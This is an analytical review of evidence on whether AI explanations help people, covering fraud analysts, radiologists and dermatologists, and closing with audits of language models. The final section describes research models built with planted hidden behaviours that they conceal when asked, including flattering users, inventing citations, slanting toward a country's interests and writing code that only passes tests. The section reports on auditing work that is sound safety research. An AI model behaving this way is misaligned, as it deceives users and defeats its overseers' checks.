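A weak correlation between benchmark scores and human benefit may mean that the metric is bad. The deletion test may have this problem, since Grad-CAM once scored worse on it than random pixels, even though it was the most helpful method for predicting the husky classifier's behavior. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness metrics an open problem, because their results can vary across tasks and models.

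The correlation between benchmark scores and human benefit will also be weak if no explanation could have helped with the task. The fox task in Colin and colleagues' study may be an example. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a study of sentiment classification in which a calculation beforehand would have shown that explanations could add little to what people already knew.

Finally, the researchers may have compared too few explanations, or explanations that were too similar, or measured the benefit too roughly. Random error in either measurement weakens a correlation according to a standard formula:

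observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. If two measures have a true correlation of 0.6 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. Liedeker and colleagues found that individual raters agreed little with one another and that even their averaged ratings were only modestly reliable, so random error in the ratings probably weakened the study's correlations.

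An experiment could separate these possibilities by using a model simple enough that the researchers know the correct explanation. One group of participants would get no explanation, another would get the correct one, and the other groups would get copies damaged by known amounts. All the explanations would look alike. The researchers would also score each explanation with the automatic metrics, without including information about the damage in the input.

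| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The correct explanation helps no more than having none | The task, or this kind of explanation, leaves no room for a benefit |
| People do worse with more damaged explanations, but the metric's scores hardly change | The metric is bad |
| The scores get worse, but people do equally well | Differences of this size do not matter for this task |
| The scores and people's performance get worse together | Earlier studies compared too few explanations, or ones that were too similar |

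Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, carried out part of this design. They drew artificial time series, labelled each one A or B according to a pattern in one region, and told 200 participants that an AI had done the labelling. A heat map highlighted a region of each series that overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the labels of 20 more series from the heat maps alone. Because the series were meaningless, participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject, as people can with photographs of birds or dogs.

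Participants predicted less accurately when the heat maps were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of participants who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. Even with fully correct heat maps, only some participants did much better than chance.

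This is the best evidence that correctness can affect people's understanding, because Baer and colleagues varied only correctness. It also suggests that raising a method's correctness from 55% to 70% may not help anyone. But the experiment had no trained model on which to run a deletion test, so it can't show whether existing metrics would have detected the damage. It also had no group without heat maps. The results concern one simple rule and one measure of understanding, which was a substitute for performance on a real task.

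### Simulation and ratings as substitutes

Asking people to predict a model's output, known as forward simulation, is much cheaper than testing professionals at work, and asking whether they like an explanation is cheaper still. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked both measures against a real decision, using a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and it explained its judgements with either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

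In the simulation task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanations used photographs or ingredient lists, and 62% preferred the photographs. In a separate experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. Here 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and most also trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with lists.

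Neither people's preferences nor their trust predicted which explanation better protected them from the AI's mistakes. The case against simulation is less clear, because overall accuracy on the real task did not differ significantly between photographs and lists either. The AI was right most of the time, and in those cases people did about equally well with photographs (78%) and lists (81%). Simulation did miss the difference in how well the explanations protected people from the AI's mistakes, which matters most when the AI is unreliable. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have scored about 71% with photographs and 65% with lists.

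Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the results. Someone who has to predict the AI's output must study the explanation, while someone judging a plate of food can accept the recommendation without doing so. The researchers also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as participants had in the simulation. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations, but a sample of 11, mostly graduate students, is too small to be sure. Testing two kinds of explanation shows that simulation sometimes misleads researchers, but not how often.

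The result of a simulation also depends on what people are asked to predict. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave 32 undergraduates explanations of models that classified film reviews and predicted incomes from census records. In the forward test, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the model's output on other inputs. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted the output after part of the input was changed. Hase and Bansal compared the same students' accuracy with and without explanations, and chose inputs on which the model was right only half the time so that nobody could do well by guessing the true answer.

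LIME improved accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, give or take nine. Explanations that compared an input with a typical example improved accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10 points, give or take nine, but not on the forward test, where the estimate was −3 points. These were the only two statistically significant results among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce one on average. The experiment therefore supports the claim that large benefits are uncommon more strongly than the claim that these two methods work.

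The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". On the census data, LIME had the highest average rating and improved accuracy the most. A combination of several methods came second in the ratings but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Across individual answers, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted success. For the census data, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. This range does not rule out a useful relation. If the upper figure held from the average rating, about 4.9, to 7, explanations rated 7 would be associated with about 11 points more accuracy than average ones.

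In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings were correlated with their accuracy only if their heat maps were fully correct. Ratings might therefore work when explanations are correct, but researchers who collect ratings usually don't know whether they are. Some participants also predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so success at simulation does not always mean that a person understands the model.

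*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids the gap between faithfulness and simulation by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. A good score on this test means better simulation, at least for observers like those in the test. It is still unknown whether better simulation leads to better decisions, and Buçinca and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it does.

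### Whether a useful explanation must be faithful

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that when an explanation is presented as reflecting a model, someone must be able to check that it matches the model, or the part of the model's behaviour it covers. Otherwise readers have no reason to act on its description of the model. Baer and colleagues' results support this: people who saw less correct heat maps were less likely to learn how the AI worked.

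Other experiments also seem to support it. Baer and colleagues describe three, by Morrison, Spitzer, Cabitza and their respective colleagues, in which researchers gave deliberately wrong explanations to people who were identifying birds, classifying architectural styles or solving logic puzzles. The wrong explanations made people's answers worse. But these explanations were wrong about the bird or the building, which is different from being wrong about the model. A faithful explanation of a bad bird classifier would also contain false claims about birds.

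The heat maps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment are the clearest counterexample. One group saw maps from a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match the normal mix of ImageNet pictures, people who saw any of the three kinds of heat map, including this one, were right about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. A map with no information about the classifier was thus roughly as helpful as Grad-CAM, one of the other two kinds. It may have helped by drawing attention to the object, or because people who saw it tended to reject more labels. The benefit disappeared in a harder mix that included pictures altered to fool the classifier.

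Colin and colleagues included a similar map, made without the classifier, and it did not help people predict the husky classifier (0.95, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM). The two experiments differ in what people needed to know. Someone deciding whether a picture shows a lorikeet can use any hint about the picture, even one that doesn't come from the classifier. But predicting a classifier that relies on snow requires information about the classifier, and a map that always marks the animal would hide that reliance. Faithfulness therefore seems necessary for debugging, auditing or contesting a model, but not for some uses where a person only wants the right answer.

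Even where faithfulness is necessary, an explanation need not be exact about everything. Suppose someone has to predict whether the toy model's score will be above 0.5. In one explanation, the score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if A or B is present, and rises by 0.1 if C is present. This gives the wrong score for seven of the eight possible inputs but the right decision for all eight. Another explanation gives the correct numbers but leaves out B. Its score is exact for six inputs, but its decision is wrong for the other two. A metric that counts exact scores ranks the second explanation higher, while one that averages squared errors ranks the first higher (0.02 against 0.09). A metric can therefore rank explanations in the wrong order for a task even when it measures the model's output perfectly.

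Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose using computational tests to check whether an algorithm's output is correct and experiments with people to check whether they understand how it is presented. Researchers would then test the whole system in its intended setting. Separating the tests would at least show whether a failure came from a false explanation or a confusing chart. Sokol and Vogt also suggest that new counterfactual algorithms need only the computational tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly on people. Liedeker and colleagues' results make that suggestion look premature, since all 85 of their counterfactuals were correct and the usual metrics still could not reliably predict which ones people would find satisfying.

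## Fraud analysts shown explanations at work

Researchers rarely run application-grounded experiments, and even more rarely run two on the same task with the same people. In both experiments here, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from a large online retailer, using the same three explanation methods. The researchers who ran the first experiment concluded that explanations modestly improved accuracy. A team that included several of them ran the second and found that explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions.

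The retailer's fraud model gives every order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves the 82% of orders that score below 500 and declines the 3% that score above 617. Analysts review the rest, so they mostly see orders that the model cannot classify with confidence. For each order, they can examine the addresses, items, buyer's device, and card or account history.

### The first experiment

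In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts information in three stages. They first showed only the order's data, then added the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

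| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 s |

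The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues call this an improvement but say it was not statistically significant. SHAP had the largest gain over the score alone, with a rough 95% interval of about 0 to 18 percentage points.

These accuracies look poor partly because Jesus and colleagues chose the orders so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the orders analysts normally review. With the score alone, analysts blocked only about 22% of orders, so their accuracy could not have exceeded 72% even if every order they blocked had been fraudulent.

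The share of orders that are fraudulent also affects which display looks best. If that share had been 15%, and analysts had still blocked the same percentage of fraudulent orders and the same percentage of legitimate ones as they did in the study, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations, which did slightly worse than data alone in the study, would have done slightly better. Analysts might behave differently when fraud is rarer, which is a good reason to test them at the real rate.

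### Four requirements and a second experiment

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) apply four requirements that some of them had proposed earlier. An experiment needs the real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants, as well as real data and real users with expertise in the task. Its design must also isolate what the explanation adds, with enough cases to detect a difference.

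Researchers can easily overlook the need to test a model's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But the researchers never tested the predictions without the explanations, so the whole improvement might have come from the predictions.

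Jesus and colleagues did include that comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues objected instead to the artificial fraud rate and to the use of plain accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally costly. In the new experiment, they kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 orders in each arm. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. After every decision, they rated their confidence and the information they had received.

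The new experiment also had two arms with placebo explanations, which had the same format as the real ones but useless content. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4. If the real explanations helped no more than these, any benefit would have come from seeing an explanation at all, perhaps because it made analysts think longer.

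### Percent dollar regret

To measure the quality of decisions, Amarasinghe and colleagues used percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Let v be the value of an order. Then

loss from blocking a good order = (β + δλ)v

loss from passing a fraud = αv

regret = total losses ÷ total of (1 + λ)v over all good orders

The study set λ, the value of the customer's future purchases as a multiple of the current order, to 3. It set β, the chance of losing the current sale after a wrongful block, to 0.5, and δ, the chance of losing the customer for good, to 0.1. Blocking a good $100 order therefore costs an expected $50 in lost sales now and $30 later, or $80 in total. Approving it is worth $400. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks attracting more fraud and incurring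 penalties from card companies.

The published paper gives α as −3, but its formula adds the fraud term to the losses, so a missed fraud would reduce regret. This is either a sign error or an unexplained change of convention. A longer version, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), describes a penalty of three times the order's value, so α must be +3 in the formula.

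Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, of which 17 are good and three are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × $400, or $6,800.

| Decisions | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks two good orders and passes one fraud | 85% | $460 | 6.8% |
| Blocks no good orders and passes two frauds | 90% | $600 | 8.8% |
| Approves everything | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |
| Blocks everything | 15% | $1,360 | 20.0% |

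The analyst in the second row is more accurate than the one in the first but makes mistakes that cost the retailer more. Real orders also differ in value, so missing one large fraud can cost more than many small mistakes.

Some parameters are educated guesses. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays with another card, so they assumed a 50% chance. They then repeated the analysis with fraud penalties from one to six times the order's value and a range of values for the other parameters. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between any two arms, so the main result doesn't depend on these particular guesses.

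### What the explanations changed

| What analysts saw | Regret | Mean time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
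| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

None of the real explanations significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. Random features did about as well as real explanations. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per order respectively.

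Amarasinghe and colleagues present these findings as drastically different from those of the first experiment, which they say attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain was not significant, so on this point the two experiments differ more in their conclusions than in their evidence. The clearest contradiction is that showing analysts the score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by nearly six in the second. Both changes were significant at the 10% level that the researchers used. The different fraud rates can't fully explain this reversal, because analysts still do worse with the score than with the data alone when the first results are reweighted to a 15% fraud rate. The experiments differed in too many other ways to tell which difference was responsible.

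The score's effect in the second experiment also shows why the choice of measure matters. Accuracy rose because analysts blocked fewer good orders, but they caught almost the same share of frauds as before. Regret hardly changed because missed frauds are more expensive than blocked good orders.

The mean times include a ten-minute penalty for every escalated order. Without it, analysts averaged about 44 seconds with the data alone, 38 with the score, 42 to 49 with the real explanations, and 49 to 53 with the placebos. Most of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save therefore came from fewer escalations. Analysts still took several seconds longer with explanations than with the score and no explanation.

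This also casts doubt on Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The suggestion was meant to explain why analysts were slower with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, than with random features, which they saw near the end. But without the escalation penalty, the difference disappears. Analysts spent about 48 seconds on an order with SHAP and 49 with random features.

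Explanations made analysts feel more certain. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest regret. As in the laboratory studies of self-reported ratings, greater certainty was not accompanied by better decisions.

When the analysts saw the placebos at the end, their confidence fell back to roughly what it had been when they had only the score. This suggests that the earlier rise from stage to stage was a response to what the explanations contained, and not just the result of practice. The analysts could tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions.

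The same three people had also rated each explanation during the first experiment, when they found LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly. Jesus and colleagues thought this might be because its explanations were repetitive, with one feature appearing in 90% of them. Since LIME came last in one set of ratings and first in another, it is hard to decide from the ratings whether to use it.

### How much three analysts can show

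The experiment is evidence that these three methods, shown as lists of six features, did not produce a large improvement for these analysts over the score alone. It is weaker evidence that the explanations had no effect.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, give 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' regret: 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% for SHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% for LIME. Their figure for the score alone is 9.2% instead of 8.9%, which they attribute to small differences in data processing. A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that SHAP could have cut regret by as much as 2.4 points or raised it by as much as 3.4. If every order were worth $100, a cut of 2.4 points would save the retailer about $800 on every hundred orders reviewed, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

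Three analysts are also too few to show how explanations affect analysts in general. Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned orders to the arms, but every analyst worked in every arm. They used statistical models to adjust for differences between the three, and the results on speed did not change. That adjustment can't show what a novice or an analyst at another firm would do. The retailer had no more analysts to recruit, and many organisations that want to run such a test will face the same limit.

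Another weakness is that everyone went through the arms in the same order, with the data first, then the score, then the real explanations and finally the placebos. Analysts approved 72% of orders in the first stage, 81% in the second and between 82% and 86% in the third, so their habits may have drifted. Practice normally makes people faster, so the slowdown with explanations is probably real and perhaps understated. But if analysts grew tired or careless, that could have hidden a benefit from the explanations.

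The analysts may also have behaved differently than they do at work. One found the experiment less stressful than real work because there were fewer orders. At least some analysts checked the values in the explanations against the order, which they might not have done on a busy day. They also got no feedback on their decisions, whereas at work they regularly learn which ones were wrong. With feedback, they might have learned when to rely on an explanation.

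Martin and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained useful information that the analysts had failed to use. They trained programs to detect fraud from the same material the analysts saw, and measured the programs' regret on 500 orders for each arm. Regret was 9.7% with the score alone, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP and 10.3% with LIME, with overlapping confidence intervals. This suggests that the analysts did not overlook an obvious signal, though the comparison is as imprecise as the original. Explanations of this kind are calculated from the order and the model, so they can't contain new facts about the buyer and can at best make something already on the screen easier to find.

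### What might have helped

The analysts' accounts in interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues were consistent with this. One said that explanations could point to parts of the order worth rechecking. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read them carefully and double-checked them, but expected to speed up if they proved trustworthy over time.

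The analysts wanted to check an explanation easily against the rest of the order, see whether the highlighted features matched the reasons behind their team's past decisions, and know how accurate such explanations had been on earlier orders. One asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. These suggestions had little to do with making the attributions more accurate. The analysts also said that their priorities change with the client and the season, so even a carefully designed measure such as percent dollar regret captures only part of what their managers want.

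Martin and colleagues tested something close to the single window. They retrained their programs on only the score and the six highlighted features, without the full order. With TreeInterpreter, regret rose only from 7.1% to 7.2%, so the six features seem to have kept nearly all the useful information. With LIME, it rose from 10.3% to 15.2%. A shorter display might therefore save time if the right method chose its contents. However, three analysts who were asked to rate the features said that nearly all of them matter when an order is legitimate, so an analyst who has to rule out fraud may be uncomfortable seeing only six.

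Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on the fraud experiment, argue in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that researchers should replace general-purpose explanations with help designed for specific tasks. Their main evidence is an experiment with 271 online participants, reported in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Participants read a summary and chose which of three news articles it described. A program gave each article a similarity score, and some participants also saw highlighted text.

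| Help on the hard questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and key sentences from a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Scores and sentences similar in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

The tailored highlights in the last row also cut the average time on hard questions from 42 to 33 seconds. Most participants in every group thought their highlights had helped, including those whose highlights made them less accurate.

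This is good evidence that the right kind of help can work, but weaker evidence for tailored explanations, because the successful highlights did not explain the program's scores. They matched sentences in the two texts and would have been just as useful if the scores had come from somewhere else. The task also suited the highlights, because Kim and colleagues had edited summaries so that a specific detail identified the correct article, and matching sentences is a direct way to find that detail. Under Amarasinghe and colleagues' requirements, an experiment with online participants and news articles can't show what would help a fraud analyst.

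The SHAP result may still be relevant to fraud review. On the hard questions, the article with the highest similarity score was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing, so SHAP was explaining scores that were little help in finding the answer. Fraud analysts face a milder form of this problem, since they mostly see orders on which the model is uncertain. Explanations might be more useful where a model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, but the retailer's system decides most of those orders automatically.

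### Experiments with professionals since 2025

The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no reliable effect on accuracy, but it included only five fraud analysts, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a larger team. New systems for investigating fraud often include written explanations, but their developers usually test these explanations in other ways. *FRACTION* (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.5, to grade its explanations for faithfulness and helpfulness. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) acknowledges that only a study with analysts could show whether its case reports improve reviews or save time.

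*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one system that did reach working analysts. For a month, three full-time analysts used it to find money mules, people who move criminals' money through their accounts. Its alerts had a yield rate of 89%, compared with 61% for the old rules, and the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. The analysts said the written explanations made sorting through alerts less tiring. But the new system also replaced the detection method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations, a flaw shared with the anaesthetists' experiment.

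Medical researchers have made the missing comparison more often, with mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Much as in the second fraud experiment, the predictions helped and explaining them added little or nothing.

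*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from explanations. The system explained its diagnoses with the visual signs that dermatologists use, and showed where on the skin it had found them. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations. The gain was less than half an image out of the 16 each person judged, but it was statistically significant.

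The result favours explanations designed for their users, but some doubt remains. The dermatologists always saw the unexplained diagnoses first, so some of the gain may have come from judging the same images twice. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen. The experiment also had no placebo, and half of its images showed melanomas, compared with about 22% in the collection they came from. The fraud experiments showed that such a change in proportion can affect which display looks better.

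A randomised experiment avoids the problem of order. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each person 20 cases. One group worked alone. Each of the other three received a different kind of output from GPT-4, which was a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that received reasoning was 7.2 percentage points more accurate than the group that received only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

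Some of that advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting statistically for this. The advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, though this left fewer cases and excluded some where advice mattered most. More explanation isn't always better. Radiologists who received a list of possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis.

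An experiment on nurse scheduling offers a possible reason why professionals can like explanations but get little from them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations had no significant effect on how often participants accepted the AI's advice or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan they had to get right.

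## Auditing language models with interpretability tools and reasoning traces

The online retailer had only three fraud analysts, which limited what either experiment could show. Audits of language models can partly avoid this problem because the explanations can be read by another language model, which researchers can run on the same case as often as they like. Auditing is also more open-ended than deciding whether to block a single order, because the auditor has to find out whether a model has some unwanted behavior without knowing what that behavior might be.

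### A benchmark of planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models to measure which tools help an auditor find unwanted behaviours. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, and each behaviour appears in four models that were trained differently. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

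The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in 2025. It worked as an agent, choosing its own next steps, and could always chat with the model under investigation. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Five of these tools read or altered the model's internals, and the other seven used only its inputs and outputs. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent had to name ten possible behaviours, and another language model checked whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in all.

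The benchmark involved no human participants, so it is functionally grounded evaluation by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. But its score measures an agent's success at a task, and researchers already use similar agents to investigate models, so it is much closer to a test with real users than a deletion curve is.

The scoring is generous because an auditor with ten guesses would still have to work out which one was true. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

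### How sparse autoencoders describe activations

One of the tools used a sparse autoencoder, the auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. An activation is a long list of numbers, and each feature is a direction, meaning another list of the same length. Write a for the activation, d₁ to dₖ for the directions, and f₁ to fₖ for how strongly each feature is active, with none of the strengths below zero. The autoencoder looks for strengths such that

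a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

In a common version, training adjusts the directions and the strengths to minimise

squared error of the approximation + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term favours accuracy. The second favours descriptions in which most of the strengths are zero, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third alone. Both options reproduce the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active mainly on legal text, a researcher might label it "law".

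To turn this into an auditing tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran the model under investigation on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme, and the agent read the rest. Such a list can show that a model represents a topic, but not what the model does with it. A behaviour that appears only in unusual settings may also be hard to detect from general prompts.

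### Which tools helped

| What the agent had besides chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The best bulk-prompting tool | 58.0% |
| The other two bulk-prompting tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, operated by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| The least successful internal tool | 22.3% |

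In the bulk-prompting tools, a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran the model under investigation on all of them, and returned the results together. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques brought no improvement over chat. The limit of 25,000 tokens didn't count what the tools produced, so part of the 22-point gain may come from the extra computing.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the four groups of models. The internal tools as a whole raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, made almost no difference on another, and lowered it by three or four points on the other two. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

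Each configuration had 896 investigations, so chance variation between runs could move a success rate by about three points either way. The real uncertainty is larger, because the investigations cover only 14 behaviours and some tools suit certain behaviours better than others. The gain from bulk prompting is too large for this uncertainty to matter much, but a ranking of tools that differ by two or three points would be unreliable.

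The autoencoder clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 investigations using chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With each of three other tools, the agent found it in 14 or 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

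### Why correct evidence did not help the agent

During that refinement, Sheshadri and colleagues could not run a full set of investigations for every small change, so they used a proxy metric that scored whether a tool's output was informative about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

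The agent underused good tools. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered a particular hand-operated technique, the agent never used it. The bulk version of that technique reliably brought out a set of behaviours, but the agent succeeded on them only about 15% of the time with the hand-operated version. When it did use the tools, it often chose inputs that led the model to respond much as it would have anyway.

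Noisy output also distracted the agent from better work. The summaries in the table came from Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and ranks them by how worrying they look. An agent that had read these summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of its own, and half the time it used them to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The summaries helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 investigations instead of 17. But the agent's success on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 investigations to 37.

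In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model, when given an unsolvable programming problem, writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a solution. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never gave the model an impossible problem. Another model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

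This last cause shows what is wrong with the proxy metric. Someone scoring a tool's output against the planted behaviour already knows the behaviour, so they can easily see why programming formats matter. The agent has to infer the behaviour from the formats, and many other hypotheses fit the same features. The score measures whether the evidence is relevant, which is necessary, but it doesn't measure most of the auditor's work.

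The causes also need different remedies. Automating the inputs seems to have dealt with underuse, and better filtering might reduce the noise. Failure to form a hypothesis may depend mostly on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve, and developers have released much more capable models since Haiku 4.5. Their results are therefore better evidence about how to test a tool than about which tools a strong auditor should use in late 2026.

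### Other readers and other formats

Sparse autoencoders did better in an earlier experiment with human auditors. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter that summarises research papers, the team that failed had only the API access that paying customers get. A follow-up analysis of eight techniques rated autoencoder features and searches of the training data as the most effective.

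People may be better than Haiku 4.5 at turning a list of features into a hypothesis. But the experiment used a single model, and the teams differed in more than access to an autoencoder. The researchers who compared the eight techniques also already knew the hidden objective, so their comparison benefited from hindsight, as the proxy metric did.

The format of the evidence may also matter. One of the two most helpful internal tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. It beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also put activations into words. They trained one model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text.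 In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it.

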